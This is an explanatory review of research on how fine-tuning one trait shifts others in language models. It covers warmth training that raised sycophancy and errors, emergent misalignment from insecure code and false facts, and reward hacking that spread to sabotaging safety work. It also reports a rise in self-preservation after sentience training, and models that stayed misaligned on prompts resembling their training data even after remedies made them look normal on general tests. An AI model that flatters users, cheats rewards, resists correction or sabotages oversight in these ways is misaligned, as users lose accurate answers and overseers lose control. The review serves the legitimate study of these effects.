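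SFT had similar side effects across models, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between each model's spillover and that of the other two. Part of this agreement may come from the data, since every model imitated the same 50 answers and could pick up anything else those answers had in common. In RL, where models learn from their own responses, the correlation between models was a little lower, at 0.63. Spillover from SFT and from RL correlated at only 0.42, so the side effects of one method are a poor guide to those of the other.

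Human psychology was a weaker predictor of spillover. When the team asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict spillover from known correlations between traits in people, its predictions correlated with the SFT results at 0.32. Claude did about as well (0.35) when it could use any reasoning.

### Three factors and some unwelcome links

Hunter and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits, treating each prompted or trained version of a model as a separate case. Three factors accounted for about half the variance. The first links narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy. The second links agreeableness and care for the user, with punitiveness and spitefulness at the opposite end. The third links honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics. All three appeared in each model with nearly the same loadings.

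These factors can't come from differences between companies, unlike the general factor across released models, because all the cases in each analysis started from one model. They suggest that caring about the user and being honest are partly separate, so training one may improve the other only a little. The number of factors is less certain, because the team used a method that keeps factors uncorrelated, which favours separate factors over a single general one. When they used only the SFT runs that raised a trait, the data supported just one or two factors.

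SFT for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and it lowered both agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged.

### Drift toward the base model

A rival explanation for spillover is that almost any fine-tuning changes a model in much the same way, which Hunter and colleagues call drift. They estimated drift for each trait by averaging the spillover onto it from all the runs that targeted other traits. This average predicted the spillover of a new SFT run with a correlation of 0.58, though it used no information about that run's target. The changes from prompting the same model for the same trait predicted SFT spillover no better.

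In Qwen3.5-9B, drift lowered care for the user by 0.99 and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the finished model. The correlation was still 0.72 after allowing for a general pull toward the middle of the scale. Fine-tuning on a new trait may therefore undo part of the earlier post-training.

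If the average SFT run raised harmful compliance by about 0.56 in all three models, only about a third of the 0.84 rise after training on cooperation would be specific to that trait. The fall of 0.52 in care for the user is smaller than the average drift in Qwen3.5-9B, so it may not be specific to cooperation either.

However, the average includes runs that trained for spitefulness and power-seeking, so it isn't a neutral baseline. For a cleaner test, the team trained each model on three datasets that targeted no trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, these datasets shifted traits by about half the typical spillover and raised harmful compliance by only 0.15. Even data that targets no trait can carry the traits of the model that wrote it. In an earlier experiment, training Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers from Qwen3-8B moved it toward Qwen3-8B's traits.

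The team ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so chance may account for much of the result in any one cell of the matrix. Chance is a less likely explanation for the cooperation effect, which appeared in all three models, but all three were trained on the same answers. One AI judge produced all the scores. A second judge agreed closely on 1,200 responses (0.92), but the team only spot-checked the scores against human ratings.

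*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) gives a second matrix, for 11 characters trained into Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO and then SFT. Judge models compared responses to moral dilemmas, and their choices were converted into chess-style ratings. Training each character raised its own trait, by 156 points on average, but training for goodness raised goodness by only 15. Training any of the other characters, including a loving one, lowered goodness. The paper suggests that the starting model was already near its limit for goodness, so almost any further training would lower it, which fits the idea of drift.

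In the same matrix, training for sarcasm raised misalignment by 140 points, more than training for misalignment itself did (115). Drift explains this link less well. Prompting for sarcasm had no such effect, apparently because the judges took the result as a performance, so the link seems to depend on how the model became sarcastic. The evidence comes from one small model, and the judges included the trained models, among them the misaligned one.

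### What happened when models became warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied one trait, warmth, in much more depth than a matrix of many traits provides. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, they trained five models to sound warmer: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

They began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, balanced across factual, creative, technical and other kinds of request. GPT-4o rewrote all 3,667 of ChatGPT's responses in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. The researchers checked a random sample of 50, then used SFT to train each model on the rewritten conversations. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models at that point.

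The researchers measured warmth by using GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate how much more likely a text is after a phrase such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer. The researchers then compared the models' error rates on four sets of questions with clear answers, before and after training.

| Test | Subject | Average rise in error rate |
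|---|---|---|
| MedQA | medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | requests to promote conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | general facts | 4.9 points |

The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the researchers estimated an average rise of 7.43 percentage points. The abstract gives rises of 10 to 30 points, which are higher than any of these averages and presumably come from particular models and conditions.

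They then added a sentence to each question in which the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the model, or said how much was at stake. In another condition, the user also suggested a wrong answer. The next table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than the original models'.

| What the user added | Difference in error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
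| High or low stakes | 7.4 points |
| A remark about the relationship | 6.6 points |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 points |
| Any emotion | 8.9 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Sadness had the largest effect of any personal detail, while anger and happiness made no clear difference. In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, but the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

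Warm models' error rate was already about 7 points higher when users stated no belief, so roughly 4 points of the 11-point gap for false beliefs come from a greater tendency to follow the user's mistake.

### Was warmth the cause?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models mostly kept their general ability. They did about as well as before on MMLU and on GSM8K's maths problems, except Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a general weakening of safeguards is an unlikely cause.

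Response length explained little of the increase in errors. The warm models' responses averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and longer responses had slightly fewer errors. But adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most important control trained models on the same conversations with the responses rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). After this training, the error rates of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o stayed roughly the same or fell, with changes ranging from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the conditions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, used this control only on Qwen-32b and Llama-70b.

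The researchers also used a system prompt to ask these three models to be warm, without training them to be. Accuracy fell again, but by less and less consistently than it did after training. The largest drops came when users stated false beliefs, up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

The cold control shows that fine-tuning on these conversations need not reduce accuracy, but a direct, concise style might improve accuracy enough to hide a loss caused by the conversations themselves. Testing this requires training a model on the original responses.

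Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added that control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as the original, and used it to train three models of about eight billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on the original responses and another on warm rewrites. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the original responses first and the warm ones second.

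| Test | Llama-3.1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

Averaged over these nine comparisons, scores fell by 6.3 points after training on the original responses and by 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. Most of the loss in these models therefore came from fine-tuning on the conversations rather than from the warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute it to distribution shift, because the training data consists of long conversations while the tests use single questions.

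Both studies may be right about their own models. Neither team ran the other's control, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on larger models and used far less data. Small models may lose more accuracy when they imitate many of another model's answers.

The format of the tests matters too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers and found almost no loss on multiple-choice MMLU. A model might choose the right option from a list but soften or abandon it when writing to a person. On TriviaQA, the only test in the table with free-text answers, Llama and Qwen scored 4 points lower with warm rewriting than with the original responses, but DeepSeek scored 9 points higher.

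### Evidence without the same training data

Prompting changes no parameters, so damage from fine-tuning can't explain its effects. Shi and colleagues used four prompts to ask GPT-4o-mini for increasing warmth, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell at each step, from 91.5% to 84.6%. The prompt from the earlier warmth study lowered its TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%. When they asked instead for empathy on emotional matters and directness on factual ones, the model avoided nearly all of the GSM8K loss and got its best TriviaQA score.

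With Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the prompt from the warmth study raised GSM8K accuracy from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed instructions also helped the model reason, but halved accuracy on a set of medical reasoning problems. The effect of a warm prompt therefore depends on the model, the task, and whatever else the prompt contains.

The team also ran RL on Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for empathy. Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty about the model's own beliefs fell. This model wasn't trained to imitate the ChatGPT conversations, so the mismatch between those conversations and the tests can't explain the declines. But this was one preliminary run, and ruling out a general effect of RL would require a comparison run with a neutral reward.

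Evidence on whether emotional users make warm models less reliable is mixed. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. TriviaQA scores fell by 4 points for the original Llama and 5 for a warm version, but by 4 points for the original DeepSeek and only 1 for its warm version. All six models in this test were more honest on MASK when the user expressed an emotion. These figures average over four emotions, so they don't contradict the specific finding about sadness, but emotional language evidently doesn't make every warm model less reliable.

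### Can a model become warm without the loss?

Shi and colleagues tried to avoid the loss by training on 4,803 examples closer to the test questions. Every answer was warm in one version, while in the other the tone depended on the task: direct for maths, firm for questions that invite sycophancy, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

Llama's warm version lost 1 point on GSM8K and none on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA. This result comes closest to warmth without a loss of accuracy, and it supports the view that poorly matched data caused much of the loss in the other results. But the model's rating on a test of counselling responses rose by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.81 after training on the warm ChatGPT conversations. The smaller loss of accuracy may be partly due to a smaller change in warmth.

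Honesty held up less well. Uniform warmth lowered scores on MASK by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. With tone matched to the task, Llama lost 8 points, Qwen gained 20 and DeepSeek lost 6. Both versions used the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the difference. Warmth may not fully explain it either, because the second version also taught models to be firm with users who were wrong.

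These experiments suggest that the training data caused most of the small models' broad loss of accuracy. Warmth itself is a more likely cause of the extra errors when users are mistaken and of the lower honesty under pressure, at least when models are trained to be warm on every question. A developer can probably avoid much of this harm by training for warmth only where it is appropriate and including examples of kind but firm disagreement.

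### When resisting pressure means ignoring evidence

Training a model against sycophancy, so that it stops changing its answers under pressure, may also stop it from changing them for good reasons. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of change separately in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model's first answer was right, a user proposed a wrong one without giving a reason, and the researchers counted how often the model gave in. When its first answer was wrong, they supplied a note with supporting evidence and counted how often the model corrected itself.

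Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones. Qwen3-8B gave up 17.1% and corrected 53.7%. All four models in the study corrected wrong answers less often when the same evidence was presented as the user's own opinion.

The team then used DPO to train the models to keep correct answers under pressure. The table shows the resulting changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

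| Questions | Giving in to pressure | Correcting errors after a reference note | Correcting errors after a user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| PopQA (facts about lesser-known subjects) | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| AQuA (maths) | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

On true-or-false claims, the model became less sycophantic mostly by becoming stubborn. On PopQA, it became both less sycophantic and better at correcting its answers, so resisting pressure doesn't always require ignoring evidence. Across the four models, this training reduced sycophancy in 12 of 16 cases. In 9 of those 12, the model became worse at correcting its answers under at least one way of presenting the evidence, though three of the nine declines were 3 points or less. The other four cases were all for Qwen3-8B, which gave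 in more often after training.

The preference pairs for this training included no examples in which the model should change its mind, so a model that never changed its mind would fit them perfectly. The team therefore also trained models on a mix of examples where they should change their minds and examples where they shouldn't. With this mix, Llama-3.1 still gave in less often on EX-FEVER, by 26.4 points. Correction, which had fallen by about 50 points under the earlier training, rose by 0.9 points after a reference note and by 9.7 after a user's claim, so the earlier loss came from one-sided data. On AQuA, however, the mix made the model give in more often, by 11.1 points. Across all four models, 7 of 16 cases still had some trade-off.

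Ma and colleagues suggest that the remaining conflict arises because the two behaviours share internal mechanisms. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to one behaviour on TruthfulQA were also in the top 50 for the other. Some overlap is unsurprising, because both behaviours involve replacing one answer with another. The team also adjusted the models' internal activity directly. Separating the directions for the two behaviours increased the number of settings that improved correction without more giving in, but only from 5 to 10 out of 36.

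The amount of training also matters. In a run by Mytsyk and colleagues on Gemma-3-4B, sycophancy reached its lowest level, 23%, less than halfway through the first pass over the data. By 1.6 passes it had risen to 34%, and accuracy had fallen from 73% to 59% when users stated a view but stayed near 90% when they didn't. Testing only the final checkpoint would have missed the best one, though these figures come from only 100 validation questions.

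### A null result for calibration

If a model learns to agree with false statements, its confidence might become less reliable. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer, lost 1 for contradicting it, and earned 0.2 for a neutral reply. It also earned a small bonus for using words such as "certainly" and "definitely".

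Sahoo measured calibration on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using the expected calibration error. This sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, and $N$ is the total. The error was 0.097 in the original model, 0.099 after ordinary SFT on correct answers and 0.103 after sycophancy training. The sycophantic model's error was not significantly different from either of the others ($p$ = 0.38 and 0.41), so despite the paper's title, the experiment found no collapse.

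After a statistical correction, the error was 0.042 for the sycophantic model, 0.037 for the SFT model, and 0.060 for the original model. Sahoo still describes the result as a consistent decline and notes that the sycophantic model had a higher error than the SFT model. But the original model's error was higher than both, so this comparison gives no reason to think that sycophancy did lasting damage.

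The result is also weak evidence that the training leaves calibration unharmed. Sahoo estimates that reliably detecting a change of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The training may also have been too weak to make the model much more sycophantic. Qwen3-8B corrected the user in two of three sample prompts before training, and the main evidence that it later became more sycophantic is a rising training loss, which is only indirect. Hunter and colleagues excluded runs that barely moved their target trait, because such runs can't show what happens to other traits when the target changes. The null result here would need to pass the same check before it could count as evidence that sycophancy and calibration are independent.

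## Training that moves many traits together

Most side effects in trait-by-trait experiments were modest, and many differed between models or training methods. But some training shifts nearly every measured trait in the same direction. Good traits then stay correlated under optimization, so training that damages one also damages the others, and sometimes improvements spread in the same way.

### Insecure code

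Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4o with supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the response didn't mention. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

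The team then asked eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. An AI judge rated 20% of the answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The misaligned answers included praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and much lower for weaker models. These percentages come from a few selected questions, and Betley and colleagues caution that they may not predict harm in practice. But the trained models also did worse on TruthfulQA and on a test of ethical behaviour in text-based games, and they were more likely to deceive.

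The team compared these models with others, including one trained on secure code and one trained on the same insecure code, but with users asking for the flaws, for example to teach a class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The insecure code was identical, so the apparent reason for writing it must have mattered.

The third comparison model learned to comply with harmful requests but didn't show the same broad misalignment. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Even emergent misalignment therefore doesn't change every trait, since a model can keep refusing such requests while its honesty and concern for people get worse.

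The training data doesn't have to be harmful in itself. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, and then removed the instruction from the data. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Models trained on them gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions had a similar format to the training data. Sequences from an ordinary GPT-4o had almost no effect of this kind.

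The team tested versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten training steps to see how the misalignment developed. For about 40 steps, models trained on secure and insecure code changed similarly on the alignment tests. After that, models trained on insecure code gave steadily more probability to misaligned answers, while those trained on secure code levelled off or improved. The link between insecure code and wider misconduct therefore held as training continued. The models were also still getting better at the coding task, so stopping early would have left it only partly learned.

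### Learning to cheat

Few developers would deliberately train a model to write insecure code, but RL can accidentally teach a model to cheat. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about reward hacks, which are ways to earn a reward without doing the task, and then trained it with RL on coding tasks that it could exploit. According to Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the model reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage safety work.

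MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced this spread with inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts to present the unwanted behaviour as acceptable. The method aims to stop the spread, not the cheating itself. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. The insecure-code experiment worked the same way when users asked for the flaws.

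Developers can also dilute the bad data or train on good data afterwards. Betley and colleagues cite work in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. In the same work, later training on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when those examples were about a different subject.

These remedies may hide some of the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Dubiński and colleagues that dilution, later harmless training and inoculation prompting can all make a model look normal on general tests while it still misbehaves on prompts that resemble its training data. A developer who has used one of these remedies should test the model on such prompts too.

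### Training a model against its own beliefs

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training a model on false but harmless answers can make it broadly misaligned. They produced wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted them into five levels of wrongness, and used SFT to train a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and an extremely wrong one was that the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

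In maths, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to more than 60% at the most extreme, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. The correlation was above 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' questions.

After this training, the models gave wrong answers in ordinary conversation but still assigned more probability to the true answer in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. However, the answers that were more wrong were also more absurd, so the models might have learned to imitate someone who lies or jokes, regardless of which answer they assigned more probability to.

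Their next experiment kept the false claim fixed. For each of 12 facts, they created two training sets that asserted the same falsehood. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training and then measured how far the true fact still outranked the false one inside the trained model:

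$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average score that a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, gives to statements of each kind, and $\sigma$ is the spread of its scores on unrelated statements. Among models trained on the first kind of data, surviving belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96, excluding one outlier, a fact about Pluto. Describing a world in which the claim was true led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

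This is fairly good evidence that the model's beliefs matter, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of data led to different amounts of misalignment even at the same level of surviving belief. The experiments also used only one training method, a form of SFT, and two model families.

The results matter for developers who update a model's knowledge, because the model may treat a true but surprising update as false. Llama Guard, a safety classifier used to filter content, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false-fact datasets.

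### Rewarding fifteen good traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour can spread in the same way. They generated conversations in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering, to test 15 traits in difficult situations. They used all 15 in training and measured seven on new conversations. The table shows scores for a model with trait training and a model with the same amount of ordinary RL.

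| Trait | What a good response does | Ordinary RL → with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | claims no more than the evidence supports | 0.371 → 0.542 |
| Metacognitive transparency | shows its assumptions, doubts and corrections | 0.323 → 0.467 |
| Corrigibility | accepts correction, oversight or shutdown | 0.264 → 0.468 |
| Downside-aware planning | identifies hazards early and prefers reversible steps | 0.372 → 0.576 |
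| Power-asymmetry awareness | protects the weaker party | 0.499 → 0.724 |
| Anti-hierarchy governance | favours open criteria over prestige or dominance | 0.515 → 0.752 |
| Universalizable fairness | uses standards that would be fair if the parties swapped places | 0.532 → 0.764 |
| Human-protective helpfulness | solves the task without harm or coercion | not measured |
| Option-preserving patience | considers delayed effects and keeps options open | not measured |
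| Constraint-honest pragmatism | pursues the goal without quietly breaking rules | not measured |
| Situational attunement | fits help to the user's actual state and limits | not measured |
| De-escalatory firmness | handles conflict calmly without giving in | not measured |
| Dense usefulness | provides a lot of value in little space | not measured |
| Bounded initiative | moves an unclear task forward in reviewable steps | not measured |
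| Controlled exploration | considers distinct options, then settles on one | not measured |

The conversations made up only 5% of the RL data. All seven measured traits improved, but corrigibility and metacognitive transparency still had the lowest scores, and transparency improved least. Recently released models were also relatively weak on these two traits. Of the 15 traits, dense usefulness is the closest to brevity, but the study didn't measure it separately.

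The team then gave both models 53 other evaluations, on subjects including deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The model with trait training did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for multiple tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real user traffic. The model with trait training did better on 14 of these, but its average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points.

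Good behaviour also spread between subjects. In one run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

The team kept the original mix of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, to separate the effect of the reward from that of the conversations. This didn't significantly improve scores on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the trait reward improved scores on seven. Rewarding helpfulness therefore didn't significantly improve the other traits, even in conversations designed to test them.

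Some of the improvement came from more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only responses where neither model refused, the average score still rose by 0.110 across 20 evaluations. But seven of these tested the trained traits themselves. Across the other 13, the average gain was only about 0.06, and scores hardly changed on tests of scheming and of deception in the model's written reasoning. More refusals probably explain most of the improvement on those two tests.

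### Good behaviour under harmful training

The team also tested whether the improvements would survive training on inaccurate and unsafe medical advice. They applied this harmful training to a model with trait training and to one that had not yet had any RL. The table shows how much each model's score fell.

| Evaluation | Fall in model without RL | Fall in model with trait training |
|---|---|---|
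| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became worse at medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the model with trait training. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trait data, because the other model had received no RL. A long run of ordinary RL might have offered similar protection.

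Their test with harmful prompts had a better baseline, a model trained with ordinary RL. When the models were told to act as a source of bad medical advice, that model's score on five health and mental-health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model with trait training fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models improved by about the same amount when a prompt asked for careful medical advice, so trait training hadn't simply made the model ignore instructions.

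The study provides little evidence about stronger optimization. It tested only one proportion of trait data, and the average score on the seven measured traits was still only 0.607 at the end of training. The error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between repeated training runs.

### Weak correlations, broad improvement

Before training, the team had tested 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. The average rank correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, and it fell to 0.063 after they adjusted for capability. Chance alone would usually give a correlation between −0.019 and 0.029. The first principal component explained 28.2% of the variance, less than half the first component's share in *Pressure Reveals Character*.

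The combined score for the measured beneficial traits was a better predictor. Its correlation with the other alignment evaluations averaged 0.25 and was highest for an internal test of factuality (0.85) and a test of deception (0.84). Those two are the highest of many correlations calculated from only 13 models, so luck has probably inflated them somewhat.

Trait training helped on most of the other tests, whereas a developer judging by these correlations alone might have expected it to help on only a few. Correlations across released models can therefore underestimate how far the effects of a deliberate change will spread.

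### Why traits might move together

One explanation is Marks and colleagues' Persona Selection Model, in which a language model learns in pretraining to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example raises the probability of characters who would respond that way. A person who secretly adds security flaws to code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general.

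In its strictest form, this works like Bayesian updating:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{helpful} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})} \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{malicious})}{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{helpful})}$$

Here $x_i$ is a request in the training data and $y_i$ is the response. Suppose the malicious character starts with a probability of 1% and the helpful one with 99%. If the malicious character writes insecure code 60% of the time and the helpful one 2% of the time, one insecure response raises the probability of the malicious character to about 23%, and a second raises it to about 90%. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters might write it 60% of the time, so an insecure response would leave the probabilities unchanged. This is the model's explanation for inoculation prompting.

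If the model strictly followed Bayesian inference, 6,000 examples of insecure code would leave almost no doubt that the character was malicious, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time. A careless or sarcastic character could also explain the insecure code, which would make a malicious one less probable. Marks and colleagues consider the strict Bayesian version somewhat too strong, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas explain.

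A related explanation concerns directions in a model's internal activity. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, compared a model's activations under contrasting system prompts, such as evil and kind ones, and took the difference:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{kind}}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation under each prompt. Adding this vector to a model's activations makes its responses more evil, and subtracting it makes them less evil. The team found similar vectors for sycophancy and making things up. They reported that the shift in activations along a vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with the change in the corresponding trait.

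If the vectors for two traits point in similar directions, moving the model along one also moves it along the other. When their cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions agree) is 0.5, moving one unit along the first vector also moves the model half a unit along the second. If the vectors were at right angles, moving along one wouldn't move the model along the other.

The two explanations are compatible, because a persona could be a set of such directions. Marks and colleagues cite a feature in GPT-4o that became more active in emergently misaligned versions. It also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and researchers could raise or lower misalignment by adjusting it. Kirchner proposed that a common cause could keep traits correlated at the extremes, and a shared persona would be a cause of that kind. But neither explanation accounts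 for Hunter and colleagues' finding that training the same trait had different side effects under SFT than under RL.

### How general is the change?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that both explanations exaggerate how general the change is. They used SFT on four datasets to make six models emergently misaligned, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 prompts from real users. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the training prompts.

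The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. This figure overstates how well distance predicts any one answer, because the team first averaged groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. Still, the pattern appeared across many layers and was almost absent in the original models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that activations from before the harmful training also predicted how misaligned a model would be on particular questions.

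The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Changing the format cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

They also found that directions don't always carry over between datasets. In OLMo 3.1, the misalignment directions from bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%. These results are strong evidence against a single misalignment direction shared by all such models.

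The evidence against explaining emergent misalignment as an evil persona is weaker. Li and colleagues instructed four models to be evil and found almost no relation between distance and evil on average. But the correlation was −0.66 in OLMo 3.1, about the same as after insecure-code training, and +0.69 in Gemma. Distance therefore doesn't reliably distinguish emergent misalignment from a character created by a prompt.

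Misalignment depends so much on the prompt's subject and format that a complete switch to an evil character now seems unlikely. The evidence still fits a more limited persona account, in which the bad character is more likely to appear in contexts that resemble the training data. But predicting where it will appear requires something like Li and colleagues' distance measure. *Knowingly Wrong* similarly found that persona vectors identified both kinds of false-fact data as false but did not predict which kind would cause more misalignment.

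Li and colleagues tested only SFT, so we don't know whether distance also predicts how good behaviour spreads in RL. After the run on health conversations, the model cheated less on coding tasks. Those tasks seem quite unlike medical advice, which suggests that distance may not be enough to predict the spread.

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) proposes another cause, the use of LoRA in many of these experiments. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. With so few adjustable parameters, a model may be able to learn to write insecure code only by changing its general character. Among ranks from 2 to 512, where higher ranks allow more complex changes, misalignment was highest at about 50. If tight constraints were the whole cause, the lowest ranks should have produced the most misalignment, unless they were too restrictive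 for the model to learn the task. The constraint may therefore affect how far misalignment spreads without being the basic cause.

### Does good behaviour reinforce itself?

These experiments bear on a wider dispute about whether ordinary training leads models toward good behaviour by default. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that it does. He observes that models have become better at following their developers' intent as companies have applied more and more RL, contrary to the classic fear that optimizing a proxy would lead AI systems to value the wrong things.

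Garriga-Alonso argues that models learn what is good and bad in pretraining, and that training on values then quickly moves them into a "basin of alignment". He expects each generation to be easier to align because an aligned model can help supervise its successor. He is fairly convinced of this but not certain. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that he left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

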